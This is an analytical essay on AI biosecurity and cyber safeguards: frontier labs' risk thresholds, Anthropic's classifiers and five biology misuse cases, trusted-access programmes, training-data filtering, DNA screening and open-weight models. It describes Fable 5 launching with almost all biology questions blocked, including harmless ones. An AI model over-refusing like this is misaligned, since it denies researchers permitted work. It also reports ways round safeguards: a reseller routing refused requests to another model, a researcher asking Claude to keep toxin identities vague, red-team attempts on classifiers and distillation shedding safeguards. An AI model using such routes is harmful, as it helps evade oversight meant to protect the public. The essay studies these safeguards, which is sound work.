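In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and said that its earlier framework "remains the foundation". The new document repeats the earlier one's wording on known and new threats and adds examples. A model that finds scientific papers and gives step-by-step instructions belongs in the lowest tier. The middle tier, which matches High, requires help like an expert's that lets a novice troubleshoot successfully. The top tier requires new agents or methods, or full automation. These tiers are close to the distinction between retrieval, adaptation and novel planning, although OpenAI also puts troubleshooting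 of common failures in the lowest tier.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices tried, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 under the first reading and 1,000 under the second. Because the threshold doesn't specify a success rate, the laboratory trial with 153 novices can't show whether a model has crossed it.

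OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A new model could therefore count as High even if it helped no more than one that people can already download. The 2021 baseline helps in judging how much danger AI has added in total, but not how much a particular release adds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, makes a similar division.

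| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps novices create one | Helps an expert develop one |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make or obtain one and use it | Lets a well-funded team manage without a world-leading specialist |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons includes using the weapon, so in that respect it is harder to reach than OpenAI's. For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and asks whether a model could replace the specialist they would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model that helped only those specialists could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

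Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May, saying that the new wording better reflected the threat it was concerned about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and leaves out other ways a model might help, such as letting an existing specialist test many more ideas.

A test of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how hard the threshold is to apply. Five teams, each with at least one biologist and help from experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against a fictional engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. According to Anthropic, the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist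 teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The result suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. But the exercise didn't measure uplift, because every team had the model, and it included only five teams. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 below this threshold, pointed out how much the decision depends on labor-intensive tests.

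### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's main technical safeguard in biology is a set of classifiers, or filters, built to keep novices from getting information that would give them access to known weapons with catastrophic potential. In the chain model, the classifiers block the knowledge steps.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same work could also lead to vaccines or medicines.

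| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya virus that could help it spread or evade immunity | Blocked the original requests |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Did not block it |
| Venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | Largely did not interfere |
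| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not interfere |

In the chikungunya and bird flu cases, the classifiers did roughly what Anthropic wanted, but they didn't stop the research. The chikungunya request came through a service that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. Its developers had set up another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older models over several weeks. Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

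In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application was explicitly about weakening a virus, so the classifiers did not block it. But knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is also useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

By design, the classifiers mostly did not intervene in the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic had designed them around novices and known weapons, while these projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds, mostly with stated medical aims. In the toxin case, the researcher also asked Claude to keep the identities of the bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That request is a warning sign, but a classifier built to detect instructions for a known weapon could easily miss it.

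These two cases don't contradict the retrieval view, because nobody has shown that the work produced a weapon and nobody has measured how much Claude contributed. They do show that a safeguard based on that view can work as intended and still miss an expert who wants something new. The cases also aren't typical. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

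Classifiers also work only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Broader restrictions and trusted users

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it no longer thought that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they predicted the effects of genetic changes on a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised models did. Anthropic therefore routed most biology and chemistry questions from Fable to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

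This greatly limited legitimate use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones. An August update cut the number of biology questions Fable passed to another model by about 85%, mainly to help with health, education and clinical work. Fable still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research or drug development.

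Opus 5 is also the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application, so the fallback reduces the help a researcher gets without removing it.

Errors like these are hard to avoid because dangerous users are rare. Suppose that one biology conversation in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will probably catch the dangerous one but also stop about 10,000 harmless ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000. These figures are invented, but any classifier for something so rare has the same problem.

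Anthropic concludes from its five cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question, and a classifier given only the question can't allow one and block the other. When Anthropic exempts users from its classifiers, it checks whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they follow its policies and how well they protect information. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams can now apply for access to advanced abilities through separate verification programmes.

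The argument is convincing as a criticism of classifiers, but knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. Several of the scientists in the five cases were backed by states or credible institutions. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Many of them could have passed vetting by answering honestly.

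Trusted access should therefore work best against lone attackers and small groups without a real laboratory, and worst against states. It also gives the most powerful help to people with the skill to use it. Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, so one malicious expert inside the programme could gain more than many novices outside it. Trusted access burdens legitimate researchers too, especially students, independent scientists and people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

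### Removing hazardous text from training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models were much worse at recalling this knowledge but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, were more than ten times easier to undo.

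Filtering works against retrieval from the model's memory, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt or that a search tool found. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the study can't show whether a much more capable model would work out some of the missing facts.

The drawbacks of filtering fall mainly on people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. It makes less sense for computer security, where knowledge of programming and common mistakes is as necessary for repairing software as for attacking it.

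Critics such as 1a3orn would object that withholding public information achieves little, since an attacker can find it another way. How strong this objection is depends on how well attackers do without the model. In the invented attack with three knowledge steps and two adaptive steps, a model that raised each knowledge step to 0.9 gave a chance of success of about 2.9%. If attackers manage each knowledge step only half the time without the model, withholding its help reduces the chance to 0.5%. But if a patient search gets them to 0.8 on each step, the chance is

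0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.020

or about 2%, so withholding the model's help prevents less than a third of the successes.

The objection is therefore strong for single facts and standard instructions. GPT-4 didn't make OpenAI's participants measurably faster at finding them, and OpenAI now puts step-by-step instructions in its lowest tier. The objection is much weaker for troubleshooting, where a model applies published knowledge to one person's failed attempt. A search engine can find a list of likely causes, but the novice still has to decide which one applies. A safeguard that blocks help with troubleshooting may matter more than one that hides the original instructions, even if all the knowledge is public.

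### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can stop an attacker at a later step, when the attacker tries to turn a genetic sequence into physical material. They compare each order with known dangerous sequences and may also check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the attacker got the sequence from a chatbot, a journal or a colleague.

Screening relies on comparison with known sequences, so it is strongest against known threats. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-designed variants of known harmful proteins. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Because it still checks for resemblance to something known, it can't offer the same assurance about a design without that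 resemblance.

Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone get a dangerous order past these checks, so it appears to treat screening as a real obstacle. No published data show how many attacks screening has prevented. It causes delays and paperwork for legitimate researchers whose work involves flagged sequences, but most biologists never order one. Screening does not stop chemical weapons, or an attacker who already has the organism.

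### Repairs, login checks and monitoring

In computer security, the simplest safeguards don't depend on the AI model. Installing a software patch closes a known flaw to all attackers, and a second login check makes a stolen or guessed password much less useful. A second check would probably have stopped most of the FortiGate breaches, which relied on weak passwords.

These measures fit the retrieval view because they block attackers' familiar methods. But repairs can interrupt important services, so organisations often test them first, which is one reason they are slow to install them. A login check takes each user a few seconds a day and occasionally locks someone out. Neither measure protects against every new flaw, since a zero-day has no repair yet and some flaws let an attacker bypass the login check.

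AI companies can also watch accounts for signs of an automated attack. Hundreds of linked requests to test passwords at several organisations are much more suspicious than a single request, which may be innocent. The study of 832 banned accounts supports looking for linked techniques.

A company has to keep records to see such patterns. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy, and security professionals who test networks with permission can look much like criminals. Monitoring often comes too late to prevent the first break-in, as it did in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But it can limit how many more victims an attacker reaches, and most of the uplift in mass intrusion comes from reaching more victims.

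### Models that anyone can download

Most safeguards that AI companies run apply only to people who use the companies' own services. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer can't monitor that use, ban the user or repair the model after release.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap stays the same, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in September 2026 will reach open models in March or April 2027. Restrictions on closed models therefore mostly delay access to such abilities. Six months is long enough for defenders to find and repair many flaws with the stronger models first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but the repairs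 help only if organisations install them.

The estimate covers cyber ability, and the gap in biology may be different. A six-month delay would also help less in biology, because new vaccines and better outbreak detection systems usually take longer to develop than software fixes.

Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with an open-weight model after release, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could undo it. But developers can also build a model by distillation, training it on another model's answers. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The distilled model seems to acquire the original's general reasoning ability without its safeguards. If so, removing hazardous text would not be enough to make a distilled model safe. Anthropic has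 a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but its finding is consistent with how most abilities improve together in newer models.

### If planning is the bottleneck

If the planning view is right, hiding known procedures matters less, so data filtering and narrow classifiers would lose much of their value. DNA screening would still help against known threats, since even a perfect plan needs physical material. Software patches and login checks would also help, because they remove easy routes and force an attacker, or an attacker's agent, to deal with more surprises. People or software that respond during an attack would be especially valuable, because they can keep changing the situation the attacker planned for.

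Some restrictions on AI models already cover more than known procedures. Fable 5's cyber classifiers cover lateral movement and other stages of an attack as well as exploit writing, and in Anthropic's tests they stopped the model from making any progress on such tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to get past the classifiers. Outside testers tried for over 1,000 hours and found no general way around them, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

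Spending limits for unverified customers would be less useful, because GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network typically cost no more than many ordinary programmers might spend on a project. Monitoring would have to cover an agent's actions over many hours, and the company would need to know whether the customer had permission to test the network.

Biology is harder because adaptive help there mostly means choosing the next experiment and working out why the last one failed. These are also among the tasks honest biologists most want a model to do.
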